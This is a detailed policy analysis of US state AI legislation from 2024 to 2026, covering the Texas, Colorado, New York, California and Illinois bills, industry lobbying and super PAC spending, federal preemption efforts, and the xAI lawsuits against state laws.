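Texas enacted a much narrower AI bill than the one first proposed. State Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed HB 1709, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in December 2024. It included the main duties in Colorado's approach, such as using reasonable care and completing impact assessments. In March 2025, he filed HB 149, which had nearly the same title but did not impose those duties on private companies. HB 149 became law in June and took effect on January 1, 2026.

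HB 149's bans mostly depend on the intent of the developer or deployer. A company may not develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, violate constitutional rights, or discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Under the law, a disparate impact (a worse result for one group) isn't enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate.

The loan applicant in the second Colorado example would gain very little from Texas's HB 149. Suppose the lender's software gives people of her background lower scores, but nobody at the company intended it to. The unequal scores alone wouldn't prove a violation, and the law wouldn't require the company to test the software, warn her or review her rejection. Other discrimination laws might still help her. Texas requires government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, but this general disclosure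 rule doesn't cover private lenders.

An intent standard helps companies because a firm that doesn't set out to cause harm can be fairly confident that it complies. Polis had also asked Colorado legislators to consider one. But software often discriminates because of old data or a poor choice of what to predict, without anyone intending it, so a ban on intentional discrimination misses most of the discrimination that Colorado's assessments were supposed to identify.

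Texas's HB 149 also created a *regulatory sandbox*, a program that lets approved companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without meeting certain state licensing and regulatory requirements. A seven-member council advises the state on AI but can't issue binding rules. The attorney general enforces the law and must give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Unlike Colorado's law, HB 149 took effect on schedule. It required so little of ordinary businesses that few had a reason to seek a delay.

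### Rules and bills that go further

California's privacy regulator adopted some of the same protections without a new high-risk decision bill, by writing rules on automated decisions under an existing privacy law. The rules take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. Zweifel-Keegan compares the rules with that law.

California generally covers only larger businesses or those that handle a lot of personal data, and only systems that replace human decision-making. Colorado's law applies to organizations of any size and also covers software that helps a person decide. But California gives people more control when its rules apply. A business must normally let them opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to someone with the power to reverse it, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools.

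New York's S 1169, the New York AI Act, is the clearest exception to the retreat from the original Colorado model. Senator Kristen Gonzalez's bill would require reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and independent audits of high-risk systems. It would also let individuals sue, which neither Colorado law allows. The state Senate passed it in 2026, after Virginia's veto and while other states chose lighter rules.

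That vote shows that a broad bill can still win a majority in a large legislature, but it is weaker evidence that such a bill can become law. Connecticut's Senate also passed a broad bill in 2024, but the governor's opposition stopped it. In New York, Governor Hochul had already insisted on major cuts to the state's frontier safety law. S 1169 would affect many more businesses, so it would probably face more opposition in the Assembly and in any negotiations with her.

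## Lobbying, campaign money and company support

Sponsors often blame money when their AI bills shrink. In May 2026, Senator Robert Rodriguez told a committee that Colorado's 2024 law couldn't withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. Companies lobbied hard in Colorado, California and New York, but public records seldom show how much they spent on any one AI bill, and money is only one way to change a bill.

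### How outside groups change a bill

The most direct way for companies to influence a bill is to help write it. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, gave leading AI companies an early draft in 2024 and another that December, before he introduced the bill. Some sent detailed comments. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that, according to Bores, some California venture capital groups declined to suggest changes and later spent money to kill the bill.

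In Colorado, a working group from outside the legislature wrote most of the final text. Governor Polis formed the group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and SB 26-189 was nearly identical to its draft, Colorado Newsline reports. The one significant change was to give companies 60 days instead of 90 to fix a violation and to end that right in 2030. At the bill's first hearing, Adam Fox, a consumer advocate in the group, warned legislators that further changes could upset the compromise.

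Opponents also make claims about cost. In August 2025, a business chamber leader told Colorado Politics (2025) that small businesses couldn't afford the state's coming AI rules. Legislators struggle to check these claims because companies know far more about their own costs than anyone else does.

Some companies warn that a law will drive business away. OpenAI told Senator Scott Wiener in an August 2024 letter that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. A developer can't escape a state's rules by moving its offices, because the state can regulate models offered there. But the state would still lose jobs and taxes if the developer left, so the warning can worry a governor even if the law would work.

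After the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, two California investment firms, backed a campaign urging Governor Hochul to veto it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, reported in a press release that more than 150 parents had asked her to sign the bill without changes.

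Both sides also raised money for her reelection. Bores co-hosted an October 2025 fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000, according to San Francisco Public Press. The investor Ron Conway and Julie Samuels, president of the trade group Tech:NYC, helped her raise money in San Francisco. Tech:NYC had lobbied against the bill, and Conway backed a political committee that opposed it.

### What the lobbying records show

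Technology companies report large lobbying totals in California, but the state's records don't divide them by bill. From July to September 2024, when legislators passed SB 1047 and Governor Newsom vetoed it, Google reported $10.7 million in state lobbying, according to CalMatters (2024). Amazon reported more than $918,000 and Meta nearly $366,000. Google paid $9.75 million of its total to two groups that advertised against bills that would have made technology companies pay for news. That left about $950,000 for everything else, and Google's filing listed more than 30 bills.

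Wiener said that Google's work against SB 1047 in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company opposed the bill more on social media. San Francisco Public Press found in state records that Anthropic spent $200,000 the next year on lobbying over SB 53, which it endorsed. Lobbying spending by all interests in California totaled about $540 million in 2024, according to CalMatters (2025).

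In New York, the American Innovators Network, a startup and investor coalition supported by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. Transformer found that it had also spent more than $100,000 since June on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills. Its Google ads on the act appeared more than six million times. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, concentrated their New York spending on bills like RAISE.

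These are modest sums for Albany. Streetsblog reports that Uber and Waymo, which had their own priorities on insurance and driverless cars, spent more than $15 million there in the first half of 2026.

More than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's AI bill in Colorado's August 2025 special session, according to an Axios analysis cited in Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*. Amazon and large health care companies each hired several. That was a lot of lobbying for a session of less than a week, but ten other bills each attracted more than 100 organizations in the 2026 regular session, according to Axios' *The most lobbied bills at the Colorado Capitol this session* (2026).

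The records also leave out much of the lobbying and spending. Reports from California lobbying firms don't include the pay of companies' in-house lobbyists, as Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms topped $550 million* explains. The social network X doesn't publish what advertisers spend. The most useful documents would be legislators' correspondence showing who asked for each amendment, but California law exempts it from disclosure. Wiener didn't respond when San Francisco Public Press asked for his correspondence about SB 53, and legislative officials refused to release it.

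### Who opposed which duty

The technology industry did not act as a single group, and neither did the supporters of regulation.

| Group | Position |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic supported it after amendments |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the RAISE Act. Some other venture capital firms supported it |
| Trade associations | NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois audits |
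| Businesses that use AI | The Colorado Chamber of Commerce supported replacing the 2024 law |
| Universities and open-source developers | The AI Alliance, which has university members, advertised against the RAISE Act |
| Labor and consumer groups | A Colorado alliance defended the 2024 law, then accepted its replacement |
| Civil rights groups | The ACLU supported Colorado's replacement |
| AI safety groups | Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 |

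The trade associations argued that Illinois was requiring audits too early because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this argument weak because the audits don't start until 2028 and the requirement itself should encourage people to develop methods. Two years may still be too short to settle standards that experts dispute, though an audit that mostly compares a company's conduct with its own promises needs fewer such standards.

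In Colorado, the hardest dispute in August 2025 was about *joint and several liability*, under which a person who wins a discrimination case can collect the full amount from either the software's developer or the organization that used it. Democratic leaders thought they had a deal on a Sunday night, but it collapsed when Rodriguez removed protections that would have limited this liability in some cases. He withdrew the liability provision on Monday, too late to save the deal.

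According to Simon, Rodriguez said that businesses, consumer advocates, labor and educators had reached agreement but that "big tech" had rejected the liability. Rodriguez's account makes sense, because an employer that buys hiring software benefits if a rejected applicant can also collect from the developer. Trade associations that represent both software companies and their customers may therefore find it harder to agree on liability than on paperwork.

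Business users can also weaken a bill without stopping all AI regulation. A 2024 California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan covered discrimination by AI in housing, finance, insurance and health care. The Senate Appropriations Committee limited it to employment, and she withdrew it. KQED reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied on the bill and that OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring.

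Open-source developers have a different problem with frontier safety bills, because they can't shut down or monitor copies of a model that other people have downloaded. SB 1047's final text addressed the shutdown problem by limiting that duty to copies the developer controlled. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance's campaign against the RAISE Act in late 2025 probably cost only $17,000 to $25,000, but its ads may have reached more than two million people.

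### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audits

OpenAI changed its position more than Anthropic did. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and called for federal rules instead. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. The Signal (2024) placed Anthropic and Elon Musk on the opposite side from Google, Meta and OpenAI. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, even though it required yearly outside audits.

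The best-supported explanation is that SB 315 required less of the companies. It lacks SB 1047's release ban and large penalties, and its audits mostly check whether companies follow frameworks they write themselves. Anthropic's requests in 2024 also fit this explanation, since it wanted the state to have less power to act before harm occurred.

Companies may also have wanted one set of rules. Tech:NYC (2025) had opposed the RAISE Act but praised Hochul for "aligning" it with California's law when she signed it. According to the Daily Herald, Illinois legislators estimated that their state, California and New York together had about 40% of the American AI market, enough to create a national standard in practice. Wanting one set of rules explains why a company would accept California's text in Illinois, but not why it would accept the audit, which made the Illinois law different from the other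 two, unless it expected the audit to spread or thought opposing it would delay the rest of the law.

The companies may also have become more worried about the risks. By 2026, they had more evidence from their own tests that their models could help with attacks or biological weapons. But a developer that had become much more worried could have supported limits on releasing dangerous models, and SB 315 contains none. Support for a modest audit could reflect greater concern, a wish to avoid stricter rules, or both. If OpenAI supported New York's S 10373, which would let officials read unredacted audit reports, that would be better evidence that its view of risk had changed.

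A company's position can also differ from its leaders' and investors' positions. OpenAI supported SB 315, but its president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to a political network that wants federal law to override state AI laws.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

That network is Leading the Future, a group of *super PACs*, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Its main rival, Public First, favors stronger safeguards.

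| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, $20 million by February 2026 |
| Reported fundraising by June 2026 | Over $100 million | $80 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Most of the donor and race figures come from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The information on Anthropic's gift comes from Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The fundraising totals come from two 2026 Axios articles, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

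*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to Public First's nonprofit arm on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for advocacy can free other donors' money for campaigns. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this violated disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis.

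Bores's run for Congress in Manhattan was the most direct contest between the networks. Estimates of AI spending on him range from $21.3 million to $27 million. The lower figure is Sledge's count of spending by the two networks. The higher figure, from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), includes $19 million from all the groups supporting him. Bores finished second in the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, behind Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

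Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the network's spending may not have caused his defeat. His supporters outspent the network by roughly two to one. A super PAC backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help Lasher, who was also the retiring incumbent's chosen successor, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

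The spending could still influence legislators who never face it themselves. Bores warned that it would deter other state lawmakers, Newsday reported. Adam Kovacevich, who leads Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. One early sign against a broad deterrent effect is that Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 less than two weeks after Bores lost. But leading companies supported that law, so its sponsors had less to fear than the sponsor of a release ban would.

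The AI committees did poorly in November. They had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to Stan. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans in close races with support from either network also lost. Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of AI money in particular.

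A high win rate would not have shown much either. Fairshake, a network of cryptocurrency super PACs and a model for the AI groups, says it won about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI groups mostly avoided competitive general election races. According to Sledge, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races by late October.

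Money for state candidates could matter more to state AI bills. San Francisco Public Press, citing Politico, reports that Meta put $65 million into two super PACs focused mostly on California. Leading the Future funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

### Public opinion is broad but weak

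Voters generally favor AI regulation. Polls found that 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act. Supporters also wrote 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about it. In a national NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of voters said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

But few people vote based on AI policy. When Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, even though it had risen more than any other issue. A governor can therefore remove a release ban from a popular bill and still tell voters that she signed an AI safety law. Most voters would notice the difference only if they followed the details closely.

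Data centers are an exception. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to them influenced important races. A data center can raise local worries about electricity and land, while the benefits of an incident report are much harder to see, so anger about data centers may not produce support for audits of frontier models.

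### Did lobbying or money change the bills?

Many amendments match what companies wanted, but this doesn't show that companies bought them. Legislators may have agreed with the companies' objections, or a governor may have demanded the same change for another reason.

The strongest evidence of pressure comes from New York. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists while negotiating the chapter amendment. He also said that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. She proposed replacing the original text with wording nearly identical to SB 53's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

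Neither the investors, who had asked for a veto, nor the parents who wanted the bill unchanged got their way. The final law came closest to what companies seeking one standard would prefer, but it kept a shorter reporting deadline and created an office that large developers must help fund. Lobbying probably strengthened Hochul's wish to weaken the bill, and the text of California's law was a convenient way to do it.

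In Colorado, public officials had their own objections. Polis had doubts when he signed the law in 2024, more than a year before the special session. In May 2025, Attorney General Phil Weiser asked for a one-year delay because he was "very concerned" that legislators had not found a workable model (Weiser, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). Besides money, Rodriguez cited the Trump administration's different direction on AI as a reason for the 2026 rewrite. He also said the new bill struck "an appropriate balance", according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026).

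The economy also helped businesses on subjects other than AI. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce claimed to have stopped 13 of the 15 bills it fought in 2026, in a session with a $1.5 billion budget shortfall and a troubling report on the state's economy, according to Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026). Spending on AI lobbying alone can't explain victories on labor and tax bills.

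The collapse of the August 2025 deal is better evidence of company influence, because opponents objected to one specific provision and the sponsor withdrew it within a day. But after blocking that compromise, 150 lobbyists won only a delay to June 30, 2026, about two months longer than Rodriguez had already offered. They hadn't yet removed any duty from the law.

Research on statehouses suggests that influence depends on what legislators need as well as what companies spend. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez's *State Capture* (2019) argues that conservative and business networks gained influence partly by giving state legislators the draft bills, research and political support they lacked. Legislators with little staff or experience relied on this help most.

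Colorado fits that account fairly well, since a legislature with limited staff adopted a working group's draft almost unchanged. New York fits it less well, because its full-time legislature wrote and passed a stricter bill. The main cuts there came after the vote, when the governor could refuse to sign, so companies needed only the governor, rather than a majority of legislators, to share enough of their objections.

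## Federal preemption, funding threats and lawsuits

Companies that fail to stop a state AI bill can still ask the federal government to override the law. Congress can pass a statute that displaces the law, federal agencies can withhold grants from the state, and a company or the Justice Department can challenge the law in court. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no such statute, but a federal lawsuit had stopped Colorado from enforcing its AI law.

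### How federal power reaches a state law

*Preemption* rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute. A court can also find that a state law is preempted if a company can't obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress intended. A federal statute can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The president can't preempt state law by executive order alone, because only Congress can give the executive branch that power.

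Congress can also attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clear, related to the purpose of the money and not coercive. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it rejected a threat to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money, which could exceed 10% of the state's budget. Federal agencies, unlike Congress, can impose only conditions that a statute allows.

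A lawsuit can block a law outright. It can also lead a state to delay enforcement while the case continues, even if no court has ruled on whether the law is valid.

The threat of federal action may be enough to stop a bill. Suppose a sponsor values a new law at B if it survives and thinks it has a chance p of surviving. Passing it costs C in time and political favors, and a funding threat adds a chance q of losing L in grants. The bill is worth pursuing if:

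pB − qL > C

If B is 100 and C is 40 (invented values), a sponsor who sees a 90% chance of survival would go ahead. If a preemption threat cuts that chance to 50%, the bill is still worthwhile, at 50 against 40. Adding a 10% chance of losing grants worth 200 subtracts 20 and leaves 30 against 40, so the sponsor would drop the bill, or might instead remove the duty that attracted the threat.

### The moratorium and the executive order

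In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on broadband money, partly because the Senate's budget procedure excludes provisions that don't affect spending or revenue. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the condition. Supporters later failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. Congress passed that bill in December with provisions on military and intelligence uses of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

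President Trump then acted without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and criticizes Colorado's law by name. It gave federal agencies several tasks:

- The Justice Department had to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi launched it on January 9, 2026, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*.
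- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel unconstitutional disclosures.
- Commerce also had to deny the listed states some of their remaining money from a $42 billion broadband program, specifically funds not needed to build networks.
- Other agencies had to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that had no conflicting AI law or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce it while they received the money.
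- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones.

An agreement not to enforce a law would not repeal it, so counting repeals would miss the effect. But the funding threat had a weak legal basis, because Congress created the broadband program in 2021 without any condition on AI laws, and the order itself limits the penalty to what federal law allows.

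The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws, and the agency proposed a policy statement on July 1, 2026. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains the FTC's theory that a company may be deceiving users if it steers a model's outputs away from what they expect, even if it does so to comply with state law. EPIC (2026) replied that obeying a consumer protection law isn't deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt such laws.

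Another difficulty is that the theory concerns *undisclosed* objectives, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), so a company could probably obey both laws by telling users what it had changed. The theory also has little bearing on frontier safety laws, which require companies to publish information about their models but don't require any particular output.

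### Proposals in Congress

The order also called for a recommendation to Congress for legislation that would override conflicting state laws but leave alone those on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. The White House published its framework for this legislation in March 2026.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | States could not enforce most of them | Removed by the Senate |
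| March 2026 | White House framework | Congress would override conflicting laws | Recommendation only |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | No state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Congress would override state laws | Not law |
| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Stronger state laws would stand | Not law |

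Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

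Even with its three-year limit, the draft would have covered a period in which state duties were due to begin. If Congress had passed it at the end of 2026, Illinois could not have enforced its audit requirement, due to begin in January 2028, until the end of 2029.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Within a week, a leading House Democrat had also undercut it, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced only the draft's frontier oversight provisions, as the FRONTIER Act. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers.

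Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were considering a stricter bargain in September. Their draft would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

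By December 4, the leading proposals no longer overrode stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

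The administration's position on safety rules had also changed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its cyber capabilities. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This deadline falls a year before Illinois's audit duty begins, which makes it harder for the administration to argue that state audit rules are excessive.

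### The lawsuit against Colorado

The first direct federal attack on a state AI law came in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Attorney General Phil Weiser on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the state's 2024 law was due to take effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, which fall into four groups:

- **Free speech.** The company argued that the law forced it to build Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice into its models. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI also described the development of a model as expressive.
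- **Interstate commerce.** The law allegedly regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened trade between states.
- **Due process.** The company called important provisions too vague to follow, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.
- **Equal protection.** The law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The company argued that this wrote discrimination into law.

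The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports. The department based its complaint on equal protection, arguing that companies would have to adjust their systems by race or sex to remove unequal results, even when no court had found those results unlawful.

That choice made it easier for the department to enter the case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important, and the judge let it in the same day. The department probably couldn't join a challenge to a frontier safety law this way, because those laws don't concern how companies treat different groups. It would have to bring its own suit or persuade a judge to let it join on other grounds.

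All three parties, including Weiser, asked for a pause in enforcement, and a magistrate judge granted it on April 27 without deciding any constitutional question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from starting investigations or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Its wording does not limit the protection to xAI.

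The pause also covers any replacement passed in the same session, so it applies to Colorado's rewritten law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. If Colorado adopts its rules on January 1, xAI will have until January 29. If the court then rules on April 30, Weiser's office could act only on violations after May 14. Companies would have legal duties for more than four months, but the state could not enforce them for violations during that period.

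The case was still open in mid-November, and xAI had not filed its motion. The company may need to file a new complaint, since legislators removed the duty of care at issue in the equal protection claim. The disclosure duties remain, and xAI could challenge them as compelled speech.

xAI was less successful in a second suit, over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused to block the ban, mainly because of xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Federal support therefore doesn't guarantee an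 injunction, but the ruling gives little indication of how the courts will treat the free speech claims.

### Can a state regulate models built elsewhere?

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against commerce from other states or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the *dormant Commerce Clause*.

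In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let stand California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens, although farmers raised nearly all of the affected pigs in other states. The Court rejected the argument that large effects in other states make a state law almost automatically invalid. The rule against favoring local businesses remains strong. Courts can also still use an older test to strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, but the justices disagreed about how to apply that test.

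A law requiring developers to publish a safety framework should survive a Commerce Clause challenge fairly easily. California's law applies equally to local and outside companies, and writing a framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. The differences between states are also manageable so far. For example, a company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The challenge would be stronger if one state required something that another prohibited.

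No state has passed a cap on training compute, but suppose one set a limit of 10^27 operations. The legal risk would depend on what the state banned:

- **Training inside the state.** This regulates local conduct, so it should be the easiest to defend. Developers could avoid it by using a data center elsewhere.
- **Offering a larger model to people in the state.** This resembles the pork ban, because a company could still train the model if it stayed out of that market. The economic burden would be far greater, though, and a court might doubt the local benefit if the same model were available next door.
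- **Training a larger model anywhere, for any company that does business in the state.** This is the most vulnerable version because it directly controls work in other states. *Ross* upheld a rule about products sold in California and did not give the state general power over out-of-state farms.

A compute cap is also the sort of rule that a preemption clause on AI development would most clearly displace.

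### Can a state make companies publish their safety plans?

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak, as well as from censorship. Courts are most lenient when a state requires a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own products or services. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the requirement must only be reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Other compelled speech often faces *strict scrutiny*, under which the state must prove that its law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply the *Zauderer* test to California's requirement that some pregnancy centers provide notices about abortion services.

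Two 2024 decisions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, raise a harder problem for safety frameworks. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a law that made online businesses assess and reduce the risk of exposing children to harmful material. Both laws required companies to give opinions on disputed subjects.

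Under these cases, a frontier safety law could probably require developers to disclose facts, such as a model's release date and whether outside evaluators tested it. A developer's explanation of when a model becomes too dangerous is closer to an opinion, and the developer could argue that catastrophic AI risk is disputed.

The state has good answers. The framework describes safety practices that the company itself chooses and follows. It addresses mass deaths and large-scale damage, while the 2024 cases concerned which speech platforms should restrict. Preventing such harms is a stronger state interest than learning how a website defines extremism. A court would therefore probably uphold most of a framework requirement, though the Ninth Circuit cases give a company a serious argument against the duty to publish risk assessments. Those cases don't bind the federal courts that cover New York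 and Illinois.

A publication duty is more vulnerable to a speech challenge than to a commerce challenge, because it compels speech but burdens trade very little. A compute cap could burden trade heavily, though it doesn't compel speech. A company could still challenge the cap on speech grounds by arguing, as xAI did, that building a model is expressive. Even if a court agreed, it would probably apply a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, because the cap limits the amount of computation regardless of what the model outputs.

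### Did the threats stop state laws?

Colorado offers the most detailed evidence that federal pressure affected a state law. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the executive order and the lawsuit as context for the negotiations over the rewrite, and the bill's sponsor cited the administration's position. But the effort to change the law began in 2024, well before Trump issued his order. Federal pressure probably did more to weaken the bargaining position of the law's defenders than to create the wish to change the law.

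Elsewhere, major laws passed despite the threat. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the executive order. Illinois then passed a law that added an outside audit, and its governor signed it a month after the Obernolte–Trahan draft proposed to displace it. Connecticut, Minnesota and California also passed AI laws in 2026.

States enacted slightly fewer new AI laws in the first half of 2026. Federal pressure may have deterred them, but the fall could also be because some legislatures, including Texas's, hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Legislators introduced more bills, whereas a strong deterrent should have reduced the number.

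These counts leave out bills that legislators never filed and duties they dropped to avoid a lawsuit. New York and Illinois stayed close to California's text, which weakened the complaint that state laws form a patchwork. Companies wanted similar laws anyway, so it isn't clear how much the federal threat contributed. A threat can also speed up action, as North Carolina's deadline for local smoking rules did. The evidence suggests that federal threats affected the content of some laws but did not stop states that were determined to act.

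### One national rule or state laws

The best argument for a national rule is that frontier AI is a national security problem. A federal regulator could use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, and could stop a dangerous release across the country. A state can do neither well. One rule would also spare companies from filing similar reports in several states.

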